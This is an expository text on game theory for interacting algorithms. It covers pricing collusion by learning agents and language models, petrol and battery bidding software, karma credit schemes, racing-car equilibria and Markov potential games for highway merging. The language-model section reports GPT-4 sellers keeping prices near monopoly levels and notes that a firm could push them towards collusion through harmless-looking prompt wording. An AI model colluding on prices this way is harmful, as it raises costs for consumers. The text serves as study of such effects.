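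They also forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. This does not rule out a punishment strategy, which could apply to any departure from the usual price. However, in 89 per cent of pairs, the sellers' strategies led back to the same prices whichever of the 225 situations they started from. A return to high prices after an undercut is therefore weak evidence that the sellers were responding to undercutting in particular.

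Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They found that after a small forced price cut, both sellers went on to charge less than the undercutter had, and they thought this would be hard to explain as a system drifting back to its resting point. Such a drop does make undercutting costly. But a seller that had learned how retaliation works in general should also avoid provoking it in a new opponent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched trained sellers with a program that began at a high price and used a grim trigger, and 77 per cent of the sellers undercut it within four rounds, setting off permanent low prices.

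Both studies found that collusion was specific to the pair that had trained together. When the original experimenters gave trained sellers new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. The sellers then adapted to each other in less than a tenth of the original training time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers with new partners and kept learning switched off, the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level fell by 80 per cent.

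The experiments therefore show that independent programs can reach high prices and that their reactions make a simple undercut unprofitable, but not that the programs usually reach an equilibrium of the repeated game. The folk theorem explains why high prices could last between sellers that optimise perfectly, but the programs also keep prices high because they fail to find profitable alternatives.

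It is also unclear how far the results apply to real firms. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) found little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, and it cites work in which enough random exploration eliminated the collusion. Learning was also slow in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, where sellers with typical settings took 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes.

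Newer methods learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used programs that choose from a continuous range of prices. They can reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six months at the same pace. In 36 per cent of the simulations, retaliation made one-round undercuts unprofitable. In the others, undercutting typically raised profits, but only by hundredths of a per cent.

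### Language models as sellers

Language models need no training period in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in the same simulated market as the Q-learning sellers. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds, which would take about a day at one round every five minutes. Before each choice, a model received the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer program.

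The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One version told the model not to undermine profitability. The other said that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both, but they were much higher under the version that stressed profitability, where total profits came close to the monopoly level. The statement about lower prices and sales added no information the models lacked, so the difference came from emphasis. A firm could therefore push its prices towards collusion with an instruction whose wording looks harmless.

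To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the models' notes for mentions of price wars. They then restarted the simulations from various points, replacing a model's notes with a sentence such as advice to avoid drastic price cuts. The model then charged substantially more. This shows that the notes influence prices, but advice against price cuts might raise a model's prices even if retaliation played no part in its reasoning. Mentions of price wars were also rare, appearing in only 239 of about 88,000 sentences.

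The prices provide separate evidence. When one seller cut its price, the other tended to follow, and the effect faded over several rounds. This response would discourage undercutting whether or not the model intended it to. The high prices also persisted with noisier demand, unequal products, sellers that used different algorithms, and the newer model GPT-5.2.

Other market rules can give different results. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models acted as sellers in auctions where buyers and sellers both make offers. They colluded more when they could send each other messages, but sellers that colluded more frequently earned less profit overall.

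### Petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations, after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations do not disclose whether they use the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such changes occurred within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this criterion.

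Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether a particular station would. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report in a summary of the study that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent. Stations without local competitors saw no such increase, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just helping stations judge demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent.

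After every station in a market had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Fast matching leaves an undercutter little time to profit, so it discourages undercutting, much as a high discount factor does in the two-seller game. It does not prove that the software learned to retaliate, because a fixed rule to match price cuts would have the same effect. The researchers could not tell which software each station used, and competing stations may have had the same supplier. Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries, a firm does not break competition law just by adopting such software on its own initiative.

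### Electricity bidding

Electricity markets are a natural place to look for the same effect because a few large generators bid against each other every day. Generators usually cannot see one another's bids, so they must infer from market prices whether a competitor has undercut them. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) trained four simulated generators in 18 versions of a small power network. They closely tested only the three versions that looked most suspicious, so the results do not show how common collusion would be.

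In each of the three cases, one generator switched to bidding for immediate profit. In two, competitors retaliated by lowering their bids, which reduced that generator's profit, and later returned to their earlier bids. In the third, competitors did not retaliate, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high prices there to limited transmission lines, which protect some generators from competition. They then retrained the generators with very little memory or weight on future profit. The learned retaliation disappeared in the first two cases, but bids did not consistently fall, so much of the high price did not depend on retaliation.

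Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, examined real bids from large batteries in Australia. Many battery owners leave their bidding to software, and two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known. The study asks whether batteries bid as if they were maximising

own profit + λ × (profits of rival owners' batteries that use the same software).

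For independent competitors, λ would be 0. Eschenbaum recalculated market prices as if a battery had offered more of its power at the going rate. He then looked for cases in which this would have raised the owner's profit but lowered the profits of rivals using the same software. The bids fitted a λ close to 1, but only when one provider ran between about 30 and 70 per cent of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Below 30 per cent there was no sign of the effect, and above 70 per cent there were too few separate owners to test for it. The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year.

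This effect doesn't require repetition or retaliation. A λ of 1 is like the designed utility that gave both warehouse robots the total number of deliveries, except that here it would make competing firms act as a team at their customers' expense. Eschenbaum infers the effect from bids, not from the software's code, but it could explain high prices in other markets where competitors share a supplier.

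### Karma: giving way now for priority later

Repetition can also help people share a resource fairly. Suppose two households share a fast car charger. On any evening, each has a one in five chance of an urgent need. Charging first is worth 10 to a household with an urgent need and 1 otherwise. If this happened only once, both would say their need was urgent, because there would be no penalty for lying. They might as well toss a coin, which gives each an average of 1.4 per evening. If the household with the more urgent need always charged first, each would average 2.12.

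Under a karma scheme, claiming priority now can leave a household less able to claim it later. Suppose each household starts with five credits and may claim priority if it has at least one. If only one household claims, it charges first and gives the other a credit. If both or neither claim, they toss a coin and no credits change hands. Households that claim only when their need is urgent then average 2.07 per evening, close to the maximum. They fall slightly short because a household sometimes has an urgent need but no credits left.

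If the households are patient enough, this honest behaviour is an equilibrium. Suppose the other household is not claiming. On an ordinary evening, a claim raises the chance of going first from a half to 1, which is worth 0.5. The claim uses up a credit, which a very patient household values at between about 1.7 and 4.7 in later evenings, depending on how many credits it has, so it is better to wait. On an urgent evening, the claim is worth 5, so it is better to claim. Claiming honestly is also the better choice if the other household is claiming. The scheme therefore works without anyone checking how urgent a need is.

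Like the balances in the consensus game, the credits are a designed state that records who has given way in the past. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) analyses such schemes for large populations. Karma resembles money, but people earn it only through exchanges of the resource being allocated. If credits are not for sale, a rich household cannot use its money to get priority. The paper proves that a stationary Nash equilibrium exists, in which each person's strategy is a best response and the distribution of credits across the population stays constant. Such an equilibrium need not be fair or efficient, so the paper uses simulations to study how designers can favour either goal by adjusting the payment rules and redistributing credits.

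## Autonomous racing: each move changes the next position

A racing car's state is physical, unlike the credits in a karma scheme, which a designer invents. The car's position and speed limit where it can go next, so a car that enters a corner too fast may be badly placed for the straight that follows. Racing agents therefore have to plan ahead, unlike the myopic agents in the consensus game, and allow for rivals who are also planning.

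The state x(t) contains the positions and speeds of all the cars. It changes according to

x(t + 1) = f(x(t), u₁(t), …, uₙ(t)),

where uᵢ(t) is car i's input at stage t, such as its steering and acceleration. Over T stages, car i tries to minimise the summed cost

Jᵢ = Σ gᵢ(x(t), uᵢ(t)) + hᵢ(x(T)).

The sum runs from stage 0 to stage T − 1. The stage cost gᵢ might penalise near-collisions and leaving the track, and the final cost hᵢ might penalise being behind at the end. Rowold, Langmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* that competitors in a race all aim to finish ahead, whereas drivers in ordinary traffic have many different and often unknown aims. A modeller can therefore treat the costs in racing as known.

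### Fixed sequences and policies that react

An open-loop policy fixes an agent's sequence of inputs at the start, while a feedback policy chooses each input based on the current state.

If every agent uses an open-loop policy, the later states can be eliminated from the problem. The function f gives x(1) from the starting state and the first inputs, then x(2) from x(1) and the second inputs, and so on. *Learning Two-agent Motion Planning Strategies from Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) substitutes these expressions into the costs, which then depend only on the starting state and the agents' input sequences. This gives a single-stage game in which each action is a whole input sequence. A car with two inputs per stage and 25 stages chooses 50 numbers at once, but the definition of a Nash equilibrium is the same as for the warehouse robots.

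This substitution fails with feedback policies because a rival's later inputs depend on the state, which depends on what the first agent did earlier. An agent that considers a different first move must therefore also work out how everyone's later moves would change. Treating each complete policy as a single action is even less practical than it was for the warehouse robots, because positions and speeds vary continuously.

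The two kinds of equilibrium also differ when the state changes unexpectedly. According to *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (2020), an open-loop equilibrium does not adjust to the change, whereas a feedback equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that its policies remain an equilibrium from any state the game might reach.

### A two-stage example

Suppose that the state x starts at 1 and two agents each add an input to it in each of two stages:

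x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t) + v(t).

The first agent minimizes x(2)² + u(0)² + u(1)², and the second minimizes x(2)² + v(0)² + v(1)². Both want the final state to be close to zero, but each would prefer the other to apply the control effort needed to bring it there.

With open-loop policies, the final state is x(2) = 1 + u(0) + u(1) + v(0) + v(1). The derivative of an agent's cost with respect to any one of its inputs u is 2x(2) + 2u, which is zero when u = −x(2). All four inputs therefore equal −x(2), so x(2) = 1 − 4x(2). The final state is 1/5, every input is −1/5, and each agent's cost is 3/25. This is a potential game, with x(2)² plus the squares of all four inputs as the potential.

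The feedback equilibrium requires starting from the last stage. From any state x(1), each agent's best last input is again −x(2). The final state is therefore x(1)/3, each agent's last input is −x(1)/3, and each pays 2x(1)²/9 from that point on. In the first stage, the first agent minimises

2x(1)²/9 + u(0)²,

which gives u(0) = −2x(1)/9. The second agent does the same, so x(1) = 1 − 4x(1)/9, or 9/13. The first inputs are −2/13, the last inputs are −3/13, and the final state is 3/13. Each agent pays (9 + 4 + 9)/169 = 22/169.

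If the agents instead minimised their total cost, every input would be −2x(2). The final state and each agent's cost would both be 1/9.

| | Each agent's first input | Each agent's last input | Final state | Each agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint optimum** | −0.222 | −0.222 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| **Open-loop equilibrium** | −0.200 | −0.200 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| **Feedback equilibrium** | −0.154 | −0.231 | 0.231 | 0.130 |

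Both equilibria have a higher cost than the joint optimum because each agent ignores the other's benefit from a smaller final state. Feedback raises the cost further. If an agent lowers x(1) by 0.3, the other agent will do 0.1 less in the last stage, so a third of the early effort only saves the other agent work. Each agent therefore does less at first and has to make larger, higher-cost corrections later.

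More information has left both agents worse off. Neither can avoid this by promising to ignore the state, because responding to it at the last stage is in each agent's own interest.

### Working backwards

Backward induction produced the feedback equilibrium. It solves the last stage for every possible state, records each agent's cost from that state onward, adds those costs to the costs of the previous stage, and repeats. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) describes this as a nested series of equilibrium problems, one for each time step, whereas an open-loop equilibrium requires one optimisation problem for each agent.

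Covering every possible state takes a lot of computation. One simulation of an intersection uses 14 numbers to describe two cars and a pedestrian, so a table with only ten values for each number would have 100 trillion entries.

Linear-quadratic games avoid the table. In these games the next state is a linear function of the current state and the inputs, and the costs are quadratic, as in the example. The cost from any stage onwards is then quadratic too, so a few coefficients describe it for all states at once. Suppose that from the next stage onwards the two agents will pay p₁x² and p₂x². If x is the current state, agent i's best input is −pᵢx/(1 + p₁ + p₂), and its coefficient one stage earlier is

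pᵢ(1 + pᵢ)/(1 + p₁ + p₂)².

With p₁ = p₂ = 1 at the end of the game, this formula gives 2/9 and then 22/169, the costs found above. The formula is a simple case of the coupled Riccati equations, so called because each agent's new coefficient depends on both agents' old coefficients. The modeller therefore has to solve for all the agents together. When the state has several components, matrices replace the coefficients.

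Car dynamics are nonlinear, and a penalty for leaving the track is not quadratic. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, handle this by solving a series of simpler games. Their algorithm simulates the agents' current policies and approximates the game near the resulting path with a linear-quadratic one. It solves that game backwards from the final step, moves the policies a small way towards the solution, and repeats the process with the updated policies.

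The work per time step grows in proportion to N³n³, where N is the number of agents and n is the number of state variables. Each extra car also adds state variables, so doubling the number of cars multiplies the work by about 64. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth of a table. On a 2017 laptop, the algorithm solved the intersection game in under a quarter of a second.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' algorithm gives up guarantees in exchange for speed. It usually converged with small steps, but they cannot guarantee that it will. An algorithm for a single agent can check that every step lowers the cost, but this check doesn't work in a game, where a step may lower one agent's cost and raise another's. Even when the algorithm converges, the result is an equilibrium of the final approximation and may not be an equilibrium of the original game.

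Linear-quadratic games with no last stage can also be hard to solve. Their Riccati equations can't be worked backwards from the end, and iterative methods for solving them can be very sensitive to the starting guess. In *An α-potential linear approximation for feedback Nash equilibria in linear–quadratic differential games*, Varga, Kiss and Schwung (2026) get a better guess by solving a similar potential game, which requires only one ordinary Riccati equation. This reduced the average number of iterations in 10,000 random two-player games.

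### Blocking a faster car

The usual alternative to game-theoretic planning is to predict and then plan. The car forecasts its rival's path, treats the forecast as fixed, and finds its own best path around it. This can make a car yield too readily. When a faster car approaches from behind, the leader predicts that it will drive straight on and moves out of its way. A human racer would expect the faster car to go around, and would hold the line or block.

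Rowold and colleagues compared this approach with open-loop and feedback games, which they solved by iterative linear-quadratic approximation. On a straight track, a car with a top speed of 30 metres per second started 50 metres ahead of an attacker that could reach 40. They simulated 260 races for each pairing of planners and timed how long the attacker took to get 20 metres ahead. The table gives average times and collision rates against an attacker that predicts and then plans.

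| Defender's planner | Equal collision costs | Attacker's collision cost ten times the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, then plan | 8.2 s, 10.8% | 9.3 s, 12.7% |
| Open-loop game | 8.6 s, 0.4% | 10.9 s, 0.4% |
| Feedback game | 8.8 s, 0.4% | 14.4 s, 6.7% |

When the attacker and defender had the same collision penalty, the main benefit of game-theoretic planning was safety. The defender gained much more time when the attacker's penalty was higher, because a defender that solves a game can account for the attacker's caution. The feedback defender used this knowledge to block, and in some races it forced the attacker to brake behind it. However, the feedback defender also collided more often than the open-loop defender.

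The open-loop defender has no reason to block. Its objective includes a penalty for the attacker's progress, but it plans its own inputs by treating the attacker's inputs as fixed. The attacker's progress is then a constant, so the penalty does not affect the defender's plan. The open-loop defender delays the attacker only because it gives way less. Under feedback, the attacker's later inputs depend on the defender's position, so the defender can slow the attacker by moving across the track.

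Mixing the two kinds of game can also cause crashes, because each car correctly solves a game that its rival is not playing. With equal collision costs, there were no crashes when both cars solved the same kind of game, but they crashed in 10.6 per cent of races when the defender used open-loop planning and the attacker used feedback.

### Solving a short game afresh at every step

Many engineers avoid the computation that feedback equilibria require by repeatedly solving open-loop games instead. At each step, a car solves a game over the next second or so, carries out only the first input, and then solves a new game from the state it has reached. This is the game version of model predictive control.

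The two-stage example shows how the shortcut accounts for disturbances. Suppose a disturbance raises the state from 0.6 to 1.2 after the first stage of the open-loop equilibrium. If the agents keep to their original sequences, each adds −0.2 and the state ends at 0.8, whereas if they solve the game again, each adds −0.4 and it ends at 0.4.

Replanning does not account for how an early action affects what others do later. Without a disturbance, two agents who replan follow the original open-loop path, and each has a loss of 0.120, which is lower than at the feedback equilibrium. An engineer who programs both agents can therefore benefit from their shared mistake. But a rival that knows an agent will replan can exploit it by adding only −0.145 in the first stage and leaving that agent to make up part of the difference. The rival's loss is then 0.116, and the replanning agent's is 0.135.

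A horizon that is too short causes a different error. If both agents look only one stage ahead, they treat the first stage as the last and make most of their total adjustment in it. Each adds −1/3 in the first stage and −1/9 in the second, for a cost of 0.136.

In *Does bilevel optimization result in more competitive racing behavior?*, Cinar and Laine (2024) compared planners on a straight simulated road, with 2,000 random starts for each pairing. Replanning with a Nash equilibrium and assuming that the rival would keep its current velocity performed almost equally well. A third type of planner acted as a leader, choosing its path on the assumption that the rival would make its best reply. It gained a clear advantage on average but was also the most dangerous. When both cars assumed they were leaders, races lasted an average of 21 of their 50 steps before a car crashed or left the road. When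 both assumed they were followers, the average was 47.5 steps.

Other experiments have found large benefits from replanned games, and in some of them the designers rewarded blocking directly. In *SGTP*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded each car for lining up in front of a rival close behind it. A car can earn this reward even if it treats the rival's path as fixed. Their planner holds the other cars' plans constant while it repeatedly tries 128 random variations of a car's plan and keeps the best one that avoids collisions.

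Li and colleagues ran 42 simulated races in which one car started behind two others whose target speeds were 10 per cent lower. The car won, meaning it made the most progress, in 95 per cent of races, with no collisions in those wins. Without the game-related costs, it won 50 per cent. Those costs also included a penalty for getting too close, so the drop does not measure the value of blocking alone. A conventional predictive controller won 93 per cent, but only one of those 39 wins was collision-free. Each planner raced against copies of itself, so the percentages do not show which would win head to head.

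*Nonlinear receding-horizon differential game for drone racing along a three-dimensional path* (Sung, Hoshino and colleagues, 2025) uses a zero-sum game, in which a drone plans for the worst its rival could do. The paper compares this method with a controller that uses a fixed prediction of the rival, in races from 100 random starts. The faster drone started behind and eventually overtook its rival in every race, so the researchers measured how far it travelled rather than who won.

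| Task | Opponent's planner | Cases in which the game planner did better than fixed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Game | 100% |
| Overtaking | Fixed prediction | 61% |
| Obstructing | Game | 73% |
| Obstructing | Fixed prediction | 100% |

The game planner has a smaller advantage when overtaking a drone that uses fixed predictions. Sung and colleagues suggest that planning for the worst case may make the game planner too cautious.

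The open-loop shortcut also loses less in a zero-sum game. *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) examines when open-loop and feedback equilibria lead to the same path in such games. They can because a rival playing its best reply has already chosen the later input that is worst for the first agent. A small change in that input barely affects the rival's cost, so it also barely affects the first agent's cost, which is the exact opposite. In the two-stage example, both agents had lower costs when the final state was small, so a change in one agent's later effort had a larger effect on the other's cost.

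Replanning does not determine which equilibrium the cars will play either. *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) notes that a race can have several equilibria and that which one a solver finds may depend on the solver's starting point. In a simulation in *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025), two cars replanned at every step, and one raised its share of wins from 43 to 54 per cent by choosing more aggressive equilibria than its rival.

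Some situations may have no equilibrium in fixed paths. Suppose the leader is on the left and the follower wants to pass on the right. The follower expects the leader to block there, so it decides to stay left, but then it expects the leader to anticipate that. Rowold and colleagues saw their solver go back and forth in this way. They limited its iterations and found that it usually recovered within a few planning steps.

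### When thinking takes too long

By the time a planner finds an excellent move, the car may have left the position the move was meant for. In *Strategizing at Speed*, Papuc, Peters and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in 120 simulated drone races for each pairing of planners, swapping the starting positions so that each drone both attacked and defended. One drone replanned by solving a game, while the other predicted that its rival would keep a constant velocity.

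The game planner won every race when the simulation paused to let the drones compute, a much better result than Cinar and Laine found for a similar method. The shape of the track may explain some of the difference, because predicting constant velocity is reasonable on a straight road but soon becomes inaccurate on the looping tracks that Papuc and colleagues used.

When the race continued during planning, the game planner still dominated at a top speed of 2 metres per second but lost its advantage at 3. It took about 60 milliseconds on average to find a plan but sometimes more than two seconds, enough time for a drone flying at 3 metres per second to travel 6 metres.

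Papuc and colleagues solved this problem by training neural networks before the race to approximate the game's solution. Training took about three hours, after which computing each plan took only 3.5 milliseconds. The learned planner reliably beat both the original game planner and the predictive ones at the higher speed. The results were similar in real flights, with eight races per pairing.

Kim and colleagues also did the heavy computation in advance. They solved about 1,800 racing games, each lasting 25 steps, and trained a network to predict how far ahead a car would finish from a given position. An ordinary predictive planner then planned ten steps ahead and used the network to evaluate the resulting position. A car with this network won all 100 simulated races against a car that was 10 per cent faster but whose planner simply rewarded being ahead. When neither car had the network,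 the faster one won only about half the races. However, each planner received a noisy version of the other's actual plan, which a real rival would not provide.

Designers can also make the game smaller. In *A Game-Theoretic MPC Planner for Cooperative and Adversarial Drone Coordination*, Bouček and Flídr (2026) hold each drone's inputs constant over several steps, so the planner has fewer values to choose and needs less computing time.

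*Decentralized Role Assignment in Multi-Agent Teams via Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Yang, Mehr and Schwager, 2021) reduces the choice to a short list of feedback policies, or roles. In its example, two robots carry an object past moving people. Each robot simulates the combinations of roles and solves the resulting table of costs as a single-stage game. The robots repeat this whenever they may switch roles. Unlike a game over fixed sequences, this one accounts for reactions, because every role responds to the state, but it includes only the reactions that the designer has put on the list.

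*α-RACER* (2024) uses a larger family of driving policies, with adjustable parameters, and learns an approximate potential function for the choice of parameters. The car then searches for the policy that maximises this function instead of solving a separate problem for each rival. In simulated three-car races, it usually outperformed policies from iterated best response and self-play reinforcement learning.

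## Driving policies trained together: when single-stage guarantees survive

An engineer who trains driving software in simulation can write the utility of every car on the simulated road, whereas a racing team cannot program its rivals. In the coverage games, this control let designers choose utilities with a potential, which guaranteed an equilibrium without random choices and let simple learning rules find one. Cars are harder to design for than sensors that settle in place, because every acceleration changes the positions from which all the cars choose next. The guarantees can fail in such a game even if it has a potential in every state.

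### A potential for long-run value

When states change, an agent has to compare policies instead of single actions. Let agent i's long-run value, Vᵢ(s, π), be its expected discounted payoff when play starts in state s and the agents follow the policies π = (π₁, …, πₙ).

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as one with a function Φ(s, π) such that, for every agent i, every state s, any two of its policies πᵢ and πᵢ′, and any policies of the others,

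Vᵢ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s, πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s, πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

This is the single-stage condition with policies in place of actions and long-run values in place of payoffs. Any set of policies that maximises Φ is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that gained by changing only its own policy would raise Φ above its maximum.

At least one of these equilibria involves no random choices. Suppose some agents randomise at a maximum of Φ. If every policy except one agent's is held fixed, that agent faces a single-agent decision problem, which always has a best policy that does not randomise. Switching to that policy leaves the agent's value, and therefore Φ, unchanged. Doing the same for each agent in turn removes all the randomness.

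### A potential in every state but not overall

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 in a first state, where their choices don't affect immediate payoffs. If the choices match, agent A receives 1 and agent B receives −1 in the next state. If they differ, A receives −1 and B receives 1. The game then ends.

Each state on its own is a potential game, since no action changes any payoff within a state and any constant function is therefore a potential. But the long-run values are those of matching pennies, where one player wants to match the other's action and the other wants to differ.

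| | B chooses 0 | B chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 0** | δ, −δ | −δ, δ |
| **A chooses 1** | −δ, δ | δ, −δ |

In every cell, one of the agents can gain 2δ by switching, so there is no equilibrium without random choices. There is no potential either, because four such switches lead back to the starting cell, and a potential would have to rise by 8δ along the way yet return to its starting value. Leonardos and colleagues give a version that never ends, in which A always earns 2 in one state, B always earns 2 in the other, and the state changes whenever the actions differ.

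In any single-stage potential game, an agent's utility is the potential plus a term that depends only on the other agents' actions. The agent can ignore this term because its own action doesn't affect it. When states change, however, the agent's action can determine which such term it receives later. The payoffs of 1 and −1 in the example are terms of this kind.

The same problem affects marginal-contribution utilities. Suppose two drones share a battery charge that is enough for only one. In the next hour, drone 1 could watch an area worth 2 and drone 2 could watch one worth 3. Drone 1's marginal contribution in that hour is 2 if it takes the charge and 0 if it leaves it. So it takes the charge, and coverage is 2 instead of 3. A marginal contribution calculated over the whole game would prevent this, because the team would have covered 3 without drone 1, so taking the charge contributes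 −1. But the designer would have to simulate a history that never happened. Giving both drones the total coverage as their utility also works, since the shared long-run value is then a potential, but each drone's utility would depend on areas it may not be able to see.

A multi-stage game can have a potential function even if the agents' interests conflict in one of its states. Leonardos and colleagues describe a zero-sum state followed by one that pays each agent what the other has just received, adjusted for discounting. Over the two stages, each agent receives the sum of both agents' first-stage payoffs, so their interests coincide.

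### Conditions that guarantee a potential

Leonardos and colleagues prove that a game with a potential in every state is a Markov potential game if the agents' actions do not affect how the state changes. This result could apply to drones watching a fire that spreads regardless of where they look. It does not cover vehicles, because their actions change their positions, which are part of the state.

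Under their other sufficient condition, actions can change the state, but the terms an agent could ignore in a single stage must, roughly, give it no reason to prefer one policy to another. Games in which all agents have the same utility meet this condition, but drivers would then have to care about everyone else's journey as much as their own.

*Markov Population Potential Game* (Liu, Zhang and Yao, 2026) summarises one version of another set of conditions: the state splits into one part per agent, each part changes only through that agent's own actions, and each agent's policy depends only on its own part. Cars roughly meet the first two conditions, because a car's position and speed depend on its own pedals and steering unless it collides with something. The third would require drivers to ignore all other cars. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) describes the potential condition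 as strong and hard to verify for general Markov games.

### Independent policy gradient

If a game does have a potential, agents can find an equilibrium without knowing the potential or communicating. In independent policy gradient, each agent stores a probability for every action in every state and repeatedly shifts these probabilities in the direction that raises its own long-run value fastest:

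πᵢ ← Proj[πᵢ + η∇Vᵢ(π)].

∇ is the gradient with respect to agent i's own probabilities, η is the step size, and Proj maps the updated values back to valid probabilities. All agents update at once.

In a Markov potential game, the gradient of Vᵢ with respect to agent i's policy equals the gradient of Φ with respect to that policy. The agents' separate updates therefore amount to gradient ascent on Φ, and Φ never decreases if the steps are small enough. The updates can converge only where no agent can improve its value by a small change to its policy. With the others' policies fixed, each agent faces a single-agent decision problem. In such problems, a policy that no small change can improve is optimal, so the point of convergence is an equilibrium.

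Leonardos and colleagues prove that some policy along the way is within ε of an equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain more than ε by deviating, after at most

16nδD²SAΦₘₐₓ / [(1 − δ)⁵ε²]

updates. Here S is the number of states, A is the largest number of actions any agent has, Φₘₐₓ bounds the potential, and D measures how unevenly the policies visit the states. Suppose two agents have two actions in each of ten states, with δ = 0.9, Φₘₐₓ = 1 and D at its lowest possible value of 1. For ε = 0.1, the bound is about 5.8 billion updates. As with log-linear learning, this is a worst case.

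The bound grows only linearly with the number of agents if the number of states stays fixed, but in traffic each added car multiplies the number of states. If each of nine cars has 100 combinations of position and speed, there are 10¹⁸ joint states. That is too many for a table of probabilities, so engineers use neural networks, which the theorem does not cover.

The theorem also assumes exact gradients. Agents that estimate gradients from experience need to observe only the state, their own actions and their own payoffs, but the number of updates in the guarantee then grows with 1/ε⁶, so halving the error multiplies that number by 64. The agents also have to keep trying every action in every state with some minimum probability, because they can't estimate the value of an action they neglect. In simulation this takes only computing time, but on a road a car would occasionally accelerate towards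 the one in front.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* reaches the same 1/ε⁶ rate by a different method, and argues that the unbiased gradient estimates in Leonardos and colleagues' analysis are hard to obtain in general. In its method, agents learn separately but on a common schedule. They all hold their policies fixed while they collect a batch of experience, so that each faces a stable environment.

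### Merging onto a highway

Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, set out to write utilities for cars that have a potential. Each car's payoff combines terms that depend only on its own motion with terms for each pair of cars:

Uᵢ = αᵢrᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼrᵢⱼ, with rᵢⱼ = rⱼᵢ.

The proposed potential adds up every car's own term and counts each pair's term once:

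φ = Σ αᵢrᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼrᵢⱼ (over pairs).

If a single car changes its motion, only its own term and its pair terms change, and each appears once in φ. The cars' objectives can weigh speed and comfort differently, but any two cars must have the same penalty for a near-collision between them. The weights must therefore also match, with βᵢⱼ = βⱼᵢ, although the theorem does not state this. The races in which the attacker's collision penalty was ten times the defender's would not meet this condition.

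The proof has a more serious gap, which is that it assumes the other cars' paths stay the same when one car changes its policy. This is true if every car follows a fixed sequence of accelerations, but the trained policies observe the distance and relative speed of the cars ahead and behind, so their paths can change in response. Suppose a car brakes, which lowers its comfort term by 1, and the car behind brakes in response, which lowers its own comfort term by 1. Ignoring the pair terms, the first car's payoff falls by 1, but the potential falls by 2.

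The single-stage guarantee survives only in an open-loop form. The simulated motion has no randomness, so if training found the true maximum of the potential from some starting position, no car could gain by changing its sequence of accelerations while the others kept to theirs. A car might still gain by exploiting the others' reactions, as the blocking cars did in the races.

In Yan and Liu's experiments, one car on a ramp has to merge between four cars ahead and four behind in a single highway lane. Each of the nine cars is a player that chooses its own acceleration. A car loses payoff for deviating from 15 metres per second and for accelerating or braking hard. Pairs in the same lane lose more as the time to a possible collision shrinks, and pairs in different lanes lose more as their arrival times at the merge point get closer. One neural network drives all nine cars and takes the car's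 identity as an input. The training algorithm raises the total potential directly, so the experiments do not test independent policy gradient.

Yan and Liu trained the comparison policy by single-agent learning, using the same reward design but with all the surrounding cars following the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of rules for keeping speed and distance. They tested both policies from 500 random starts in three kinds of traffic. Collision counts are averages over five training runs. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, measures discomfort.

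| Surrounding cars | Merging car's policy | Collisions in 500 | Average closest distance (m) | Average speed (m/s) | Average jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained | Jointly trained | 0 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 0.25 |
| Jointly trained | Single-agent | 0 | 30.2 | 12.0 | 11.22 |
| Rule-based | Jointly trained | 0 | 13.6 | 5.7 | 2.26 |
| Rule-based | Single-agent | 0 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 9.76 |
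| Constant speed | Jointly trained | 15.4 | 25.8 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| Constant speed | Single-agent | 15.6 | 11.5 | 2.1 | 1.12 |

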